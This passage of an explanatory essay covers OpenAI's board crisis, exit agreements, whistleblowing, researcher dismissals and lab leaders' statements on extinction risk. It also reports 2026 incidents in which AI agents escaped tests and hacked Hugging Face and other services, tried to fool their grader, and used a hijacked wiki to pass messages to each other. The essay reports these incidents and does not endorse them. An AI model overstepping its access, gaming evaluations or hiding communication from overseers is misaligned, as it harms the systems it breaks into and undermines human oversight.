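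Her third example did concern safety. Toner said Altman gave the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She gave no details on the podcast, but Keach Hagey described a likely instance in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Hagey reported that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

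In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever later testified that he had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper. He also testified that he had at one point supported removing her, so Altman had at least one director's support, whether or not he misled the others.

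Altman has said that he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection. Toner says that there is no single decisive example because Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, and that the directors stopped believing him only after years of this.

### Sutskever's memorandum

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but did not think it feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. In autumn 2023 the independent directors asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page document, which he began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving him a chance to answer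 the charges.

Sutskever described all this under oath in October 2025, and a LessWrong user posted part of his testimony as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. His testimony weakens the memorandum considerably. Most or all of the screenshots had come from one person, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether OpenAI's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought the GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before the joint safety board. Sutskever had not asked Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone before the safety board, and realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman wanted it to. He had also written that Brockman was "essentially fired" from an earlier job, again relying on Murati's word without asking Brockman.

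He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. But he said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

Sutskever repeated his main accusation against Altman in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk lost because he had sued too late. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes him confirming the "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever now runs a competing company, which gives him a motive to criticise Altman, but he also had reasons to protect OpenAI, because he still owns a stake in it and believed it was paying his legal fees.

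Toner told the same court by video that there had been "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman acknowledged under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie", The Next Web reported. Most people could truthfully say the same, so this is weak evidence of what he told the board.

Five witnesses at the trial called Altman dishonest, but their evidence was not entirely independent. Sutskever relied on Murati, and Toner's account of the executives' complaints relied partly on screenshots the executives had sent to the board. The directors' first-hand evidence is more useful. Toner could know that nobody had told the directors about ChatGPT, and could check how many additions to GPT-4 the joint safety board had approved.

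### Was the dismissal about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it, and that they dismissed him because trust had broken down. Taylor, who chaired the new board, answered Toner in a statement to the podcast. He quoted the firm's conclusion that the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", but did not address her specific examples. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not shown the full report to its employees, the press or the public, who therefore cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

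Toner and the law firm can both be right. Even if no particular product worried the directors, they could have decided that they could not do their job if they couldn't believe what Altman told them about safety. In the same way, an auditor who has found no theft may still resign because a company's accounts are unreliable.

Most of the directors' complaints were about management: the startup fund, the launch of ChatGPT, the quarrel over Toner's paper and the treatment of executives. The complaints about safety concerned whether OpenAI and Microsoft had followed their own review process. None of the published evidence shows that Altman hid a test result revealing a dangerous model, and he had said publicly, on his blog in 2015, that AI might kill everyone. If the accusations are true, he misled the directors about the precautions rather than about the danger.

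### A test in India and a stolen conversation

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the joint safety board had approved it. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI announced this. Hagey reported that neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's directors. One director found out when an employee stopped her in the hallway as she was leaving.

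The public learned of the test in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, described it to *The New York Times*. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in India, but later admitted using an early version of GPT-4. No law required either company to tell the public. Microsoft, not OpenAI, ran the test, and there is no evidence that it hurt anyone. But the safety review was of little use if Microsoft could skip it and OpenAI's directors heard about that only by chance.

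In the second incident, in early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions, though not from the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. *The New York Times* revealed the theft in July 2024.

OpenAI's executives gave two reasons for not announcing the theft. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The first reason probably meant they had no legal duty to announce it, since American breach laws mainly protect personal data. The second was a judgement about national security that they made without asking the government. If OpenAI's technology was as important as its founders thought, officials had good reason to want to know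 how well it was protected.

OpenAI did tell its board this time, so its handling of the theft is an example of a company withholding a fact about risk from the public, but it isn't evidence that Altman kept information from his directors.

### The summer of 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems. It suspected an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The attackers were OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test.

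According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. An alert inside OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to investigate, and they found the evidence on 20 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face learned who was responsible only that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

OpenAI announced what had happened almost as soon as it knew, but its first account was less complete than it looked. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack when the two companies made contact, but did not say that its own alert had come three days after Hugging Face's announcement. By the time OpenAI noticed, the FBI also knew about the attack, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days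 to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. OpenAI also wrote at first that its models had been looking for the answers to a test. The outside investigators later found that the models could already produce answers and were mainly looking for ways to fool the program that marked them. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, so this was probably an honest mistake.

More came out on 28 July, when an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, said that the agents had also broken into the assets of one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used accounts on four other services during the attack, but it did not name the services.

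On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report that included some embarrassing facts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before an alert on 27 June, and how the employees on duty that day decided the test could continue. Agents also broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI accepted that it could have responded earlier, but it left the instructions it had given the agents out of the report.

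OpenAI also gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and thought. Their 91-page analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to study, but it was far more than outsiders had learned about the events of 2022 or 2023. (OpenAI later dismissed two employees who had helped to investigate the attack, for reasons they dispute.)

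Other companies soon made similar admissions. Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's, and by 9 September it had disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Meta and Google confirmed the hacks. OpenAI's admission may have prompted the other companies to check their own records, or it may have made silence riskier.

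OpenAI was slower to disclose an incident that no victim had reported. In spring 2026 its agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

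### Choice, exposure or duty

| Event | When it happened | Who was told or found out first | When the public learned | Did a law require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Late 2022 | An OpenAI director, from an employee | June 2024, from a former employee | No |
| Theft of OpenAI's messages | Early 2023 | OpenAI's staff and board, in April | July 2024, from a newspaper | Probably not |
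| Agents on the German wiki | Spring 2026 | OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before confirming it | By 5 September 2026, from outside researchers | Unclear in the EU |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, which detected it | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Not in California; unclear in the EU |

Disclosure has become much faster. The public learned about the test in India after about a year and a half and about the theft after more than a year, but learned who was behind the attack on Hugging Face only eight days after it happened. This comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because the victim in 2026 was another company that had already announced the attack and was trying to find the culprit. The 2023 thief took OpenAI's own secrets, so OpenAI could keep quiet without withholding information from another victim.

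Most of the improvement therefore came from exposure by outsiders. Hugging Face revealed the attack, and outside researchers revealed the wiki. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have come forward if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack. OpenAI's staff had treated the June alert as a technical problem, and the public did not hear about the alert for two months.

OpenAI's openness was also partly a choice. It could have admitted responsibility without publishing the warnings it had missed or letting outsiders read the agents' transcripts. It has since searched its records for other incidents and notified the organisations affected, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It was under great pressure by then, and Alabama's attorney general had already demanded documents, but many companies in that position publish as little as they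 can.

Legal duty has played the smallest part in disclosure. California's AI law requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Mission Local reported that the state therefore decided the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold. The EU requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it is unclear how serious an incident must be, or whether the rule covers unreleased models. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems.

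That may be changing. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine AI companies up to 3% of their yearly sales under these rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies about the incidents, and that formal investigations could open that month.

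## What happened to employees who wanted to speak about risk?

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. This left him free to criticise the company that June, when he told *The New York Times* about the GPT-4 test in India and said OpenAI was racing recklessly to build AGI. Others who left had signed the agreement, promising never to criticise OpenAI.

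### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. Units vest, which means that employees earn them by working for a set time, and people who leave a company normally keep whatever has vested. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had made this conditional on silence. She described the documents in a second article five days later. The arrangement worked like this:

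1. The rules for the units gave departing employees 60 days to sign a "release" or lose what they had earned. This sounded harmless, because a release is usually just a promise not to sue.
2. People saw the actual release only when they left. It included a non-disparagement clause with no end date.
3. It also forbade them to reveal that the clause existed.
4. In two cases that Piper examined, the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.
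5. OpenAI was a private company, so even people who kept their units could usually sell them only in sales that it organised, and it could exclude them.

The secrecy made the ban on criticism much more effective. If a safety researcher left and said nothing, outsiders could easily assume that nothing was wrong, because they did not know that OpenAI had made silence a condition of keeping vested equity. Recruits who asked former employees about the company could not know that the answers left out any criticism. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left in 2023, later wrote that he had signed only to avoid losing his equity.

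Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that his units were worth about $1.7 million, and wrote on LessWrong that they probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family owned at most $2 million, and refusing to sign could have left them with at most $300,000. He also risked losing any later growth in the units' value. Investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in early 2024 and $500 billion in October 2025, so his units might have been worth nearly $10 million by then, or somewhat less if OpenAI had issued many new ones. To keep them, he only had to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI.

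Kokotajlo was still bound by the agreement he made when he joined OpenAI to keep its confidential information secret. By refusing to sign a second agreement, he kept the right to give his opinion of the company.

Sam Altman apologised on X the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision allowing it to do so should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. But Piper found his signature on company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI this power. Chief executives sign many legal documents without reading every page, so the signature does not prove that he lied, but it makes him responsible for the provision, and he accepted that responsibility. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but this is only a partial defence because people who believed the threat had already kept quiet.

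Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former employees from the non-disparagement clause, unless it had promised not to disparage them in return.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had begun removing the terms in June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, so people who refused to sign risked losing only their severance pay. McCandlish also regretted that some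 agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his agreement had clearly barred him from discussing its existence.

### Two departures in spring 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that his team had been struggling to get enough computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

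Leike could make his main complaint without disclosing technical secrets, because it was about priorities. Other safety researchers left more quietly. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly thirty people who had worked on the risks of AGI were gone by August. He also described a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish research about these risks, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

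In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder reported that OpenAI dismissed his colleague Pavel Izmailov at the same time. As Mowshowitz pointed out in a newsletter that June, most of what the public knows about Aschenbrenner's case comes from Aschenbrenner himself. He said that he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies, and shared it with colleagues. A few weeks later a major security incident prompted him to share it with some of the directors too, and OpenAI's personnel department gave him a warning for this. The official reason for his dismissal was that he had sent a different document, about safety and security on the way to AGI, to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had first removed anything sensitive. According to him, OpenAI cited a line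 about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 as an example of a confidential detail, although its leaders had discussed similar dates in public. He also said he was told that he was dismissed rather than warned because of the security memo.

OpenAI answered that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". It disputed his description of its security, and said that before he was hired it had dealt with the 2023 theft of its internal messages and told the board about it. Both sides agree that he sent the document to outsiders, but they disagree about whether it contained anything secret and whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee who did the same thing but had not annoyed its managers. Nobody outside the dispute can settle these questions without seeing the document and knowing how OpenAI treated similar cases.

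### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to VentureBeat, the signers were eleven current or former OpenAI employees, a current Google DeepMind researcher who had previously worked at Anthropic, and a former DeepMind researcher. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

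The signatories thought AI's risks ranged from deeper inequality to human extinction. They wrote, in a passage quoted by Axios, that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Until governments could provide that oversight, employees were among the few people who could warn the public. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by taking away money people have already earned.
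2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let employees raise these concerns openly, including with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after the other routes have failed.

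Ordinary whistleblower protection did not solve the problem because it mostly covers people who report illegal conduct, and in 2024 hardly any law regulated the dangers the signatories cared about most. For example, a company could legally train a model that its own staff thought might escape human control.

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. Joshua Achiam, a researcher there, objected to the fourth principle because it would let individual safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and a leak from a frontier laboratory could itself be dangerous. This objection is serious, but the signatories had partly anticipated it by accepting that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use that first. They did not say who would decide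 that the process had failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused the company of recklessness but gave few details. The criticism is fair, since readers had little to check. But the signatories were also asking for permission to give details, and most of them could have broken a confidentiality agreement by giving them without it. Kokotajlo's account of the test in India, published the same day, was specific, and Microsoft eventually confirmed its main point.

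### The complaint to the SEC

Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator that protects investors. In a letter to its chairman dated 1 July 2024, they alleged that OpenAI had used illegally restrictive non-disclosure agreements. According to *The Washington Post*, which obtained the letter, they said staff had needed the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up the rewards that the government pays to whistleblowers. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to the agency.

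OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. But the complaint was also about whether people could speak to the government, which removing those terms did not address. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long campaigned against such agreements, asked OpenAI to show him the new wording and to say how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and how many had received it. Five other senators had written to Altman in July with questions about employee agreements, according to the Whistleblowers Blog.

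The complaint remained an allegation. The SEC's rules concern violations of securities law, so even if the agency had agreed with the whole complaint, the rules would have helped someone who believed that OpenAI was deceiving investors about a danger, but not someone who thought that a lawful project was too dangerous.

### The dismissals of 2026

By 2026 employees of AI companies were criticising the companies more openly. On 10 September Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote online that the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10%. The next day a colleague, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy to be allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic by warning about AI that improves itself. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

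*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) collected these remarks but found no report linking them to the dismissals. OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

The investigation seems to have begun with an article in *The Information* on 1 September, which reported security concerns about a technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. The technique reportedly improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of the model's design and tried to find the source.

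Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on the inquiry. In September, OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The staff suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which had studied the Hugging Face attack with METR. The investigators found that the chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time.

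On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied leaking concerns about Astra to *The Information* or doing anything wrong in their contacts with METR. They asked OpenAI to make sure people could still monitor its most advanced models, to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, and to protect open discussion of safety. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict its access. They also wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

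Each also gave a separate account on X:

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | What OpenAI said was wrong, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Worked on the same investigation, and with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
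| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Reading an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it |

Korbak said he was given a reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. Balesni called the official explanation a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to them if it had specific concerns.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI answered the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with their recommendations and did not dismiss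 people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

These accounts can be reconciled. An inquiry into one leak could have uncovered a different violation by each person, which would explain why they heard different reasons. "Mishandled" is also broad enough to describe either giving a competitor the design of a model or having a harmless conversation about work on an app that the company had not approved. OpenAI has not published evidence of the more serious kind of violation.

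The disappearing messages are also inconclusive, because people leaking secrets would use them, but so would many people who value their privacy. By using them to discuss work, the three made it harder for OpenAI to check what they had shared and lost what might have been their best evidence of innocence.

OpenAI had good reasons to worry about leaks. A few weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging a meeting room used by its executives. Employers also often keep the details of a dismissal private, partly to protect the people they dismiss. But OpenAI could still have given each of the three a written explanation, and if Korbak's account is right, it gave him none.

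The evidence that OpenAI punished the three for their public opinions is weak. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had expressed similar views in July by signing an open letter calling for a slowdown. The claim that OpenAI punished them for working closely with outside investigators is more plausible, because Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI gave them that reason. OpenAI could still have been right if either of them told the investigators something he had no permission to share. Either way, the dismissals may well frighten other employees. Someone who saw colleagues unlock their private phones and then lose their jobs would hesitate to talk to METR, even with permission.

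On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the group, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer eleven sets of questions.

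Casar's group also pointed to an earlier, far less publicized warning. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that quick testing was necessary to meet the release schedule. The employees had raised the problem internally, as companies want people to do, without success. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. It now says that its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the records, which suggests that the two employees were right that better monitoring was possible.

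### Confidentiality and warning

AI companies need some secrecy for reasons that people who fear AI should accept. Spies and criminals want to steal the models. A published method could also help a less careful developer, which is why MIRI restricted what its own researchers could share. And a company that expects leaks may tell its safety staff less about the systems they are supposed to make safe.

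But confidentiality also lets a company decide whether the public hears about dangers it has created. In the law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Katyal argues that trade secrecy often prevents outsiders from examining algorithms, and that protecting whistleblowers would help correct this. Katyal cites Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Several federal inquiries followed, but Wylie had to risk being sued for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

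People can sometimes warn about a danger without revealing technical secrets. If Astra's design makes its reasoning harder to monitor, the public has good reason to know that, and OpenAI could disclose it without explaining how to build the model. But an employee may need to show the technical details to prove that the danger is real, and somebody has to see them before deciding whether to believe the warning.

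A fair channel would therefore need an outside body with enough technical expertise to judge the evidence and a duty to keep it confidential. The body should not compete with the company or depend on it for money or continued access. It would need the power to demand documents and to require the company to respond by a deadline. METR needs the companies' permission to see anything, so it could not easily play this role without new legal powers.

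Employees would also need to be able to report dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that conduct can be risky and violate a company's own safety policy without being illegal. They suggest that lawmakers consider protecting people who report such risks in good faith. This would protect an employee who honestly reported a danger and turned out to be wrong, but not one who sold the same information to a competitor.

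Employees need to keep their earned equity and have a way to report anonymously. Anonymity gives limited protection when only five people at a company may know about a particular test, so a ban on retaliation matters more. Employees also need to be allowed to publish the warning, though not necessarily the technical details, if the body that receives it fails to act. To answer Achiam's objection, permission to publish could depend on something definite, such as a missed deadline, instead of the employee's own opinion that the body had failed.

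The company needs protection too, because someone who really has leaked secrets could claim to be a whistleblower. An independent body could have examined the 2026 case without making anything public. It could have read what OpenAI's investigators collected, asked Greenblatt what he had received, checked which contacts with METR the company had approved, and given both sides a written decision.

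## Did laboratory leaders say less about extinction than they believed, or more?

Some critics accuse the leaders of AI laboratories of hiding how much they fear AI, while others accuse them of pretending to fear it so that their products seem powerful. Both charges could be right about different people, or about one person in different years, but not about the same remark. The simplest way to test them is to compare what a leader told different audiences at about the same time.

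### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified about AI to a subcommittee of the US Senate. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which he called his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was. Altman answered by talking about jobs.

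Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who was testifying beside Altman, told the senators that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that they should find out what was. Altman then said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

The chairman had just quoted Altman's 2015 view, so Altman could hardly have hidden it. He also proposed an agency to license powerful models and suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. But his warning to lawmakers, who could have acted on it, was vaguer than the one he had given technology investors and entrepreneurs four months earlier, in January, when he said the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

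Altman was blunter two weeks after the hearing. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI figures signed it, as Geudens (2026) recalls in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*. Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were among them, so the leaders of the three companies had now publicly acknowledged the possibility of extinction.

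The signatories committed themselves to very little, though. The statement contains no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. The organisers said they kept it short because experts found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The statement is hard to dismiss as advertising. The executives may have had other motives for signing, but many of the signatories were academics with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton did not need the executives to persuade him, and he had just left Google so that he could speak freely.

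Some leaders then said less as the politics of AI changed. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous", although he had proposed licences himself two years before. His reversal on the law does not show what he believed about the danger. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes chief executives who had announced they were trying to build superintelligence and later stopped talking about it, "without much changing their research programs". By September 2026 Altman was warning of the danger again. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that he and other OpenAI leaders had said AI was speeding into a scary phase that people might not control.

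### Amodei and Hassabis

Amodei testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023. He spent most of his time on biological weapons, which he thought AI might help people make within two or three years, and treated threats to humanity as a whole as a more distant possibility. That October he said on a podcast that there was a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, but his prepared testimony had included no such figure.

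In November 2024 Dario Amodei did not think humanity was in any immediate danger, according to Hays (2024). This is a reporter's paraphrase, and it fits the 2023 estimate if he meant the models of the time. He was attacking the argument that AI is "just math" and needs no regulation, so he was not playing AI down. In July 2025 he objected to the label "doomer" in an emotional interview (Fortune, 2025). That September he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

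He continued to warn of AI's dangers. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a list of risks he gave, ending with an existential threat. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay of warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises his expectation that within a year or two the world would face a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning machines as capable as Nobel laureates that work by themselves.

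Amodei's estimate hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, which is evidence against both the accusation that he understated his fear and the accusation that he exaggerated it. It would be odd to admit to a 25% chance of disaster while hiding a much greater fear, and if he was inventing the fear for customers, he began early and stayed consistent. His descriptions of the outcome varied in how specific they were. "Really, really badly" could mean the death of everyone, a permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that killed millions, so a listener could assume the mildest of these.

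Hassabis has been more guarded than either. In October 2023, before a summit on AI safety in Britain, he said that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, a milder comparison than the one to nuclear war in the statement he had signed in May. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had no figure for the probability of doom, because a figure would imply more precision than anyone had, but that the probability was "definitely non-zero". His reason is good, though also convenient for the head of a Google division. He is not known to have given a figure in private that could be compared with his public statements.

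### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and had done the same job at OpenAI. A reporter who interviewed him told PBS NewsHour that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety (transcript posted by TPT, a public television station).

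In seven posts, Coxon said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the distinction he drew between them. He said staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would be as responsible. Anthropic was founded on this race argument, and Coxon gave it as his reason for leaving.

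In his third post, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers understated their fears. They "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard "the same people express fear privately".

*I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 complaint about OpenAI's "shiny products". *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, which shows that he wanted attention, as people with a warning normally do. Paddo thinks the thread spread mainly because people who still worked at the laboratories agreed with it in public.

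Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was the most direct, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Researchers, he wrote, had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He added that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

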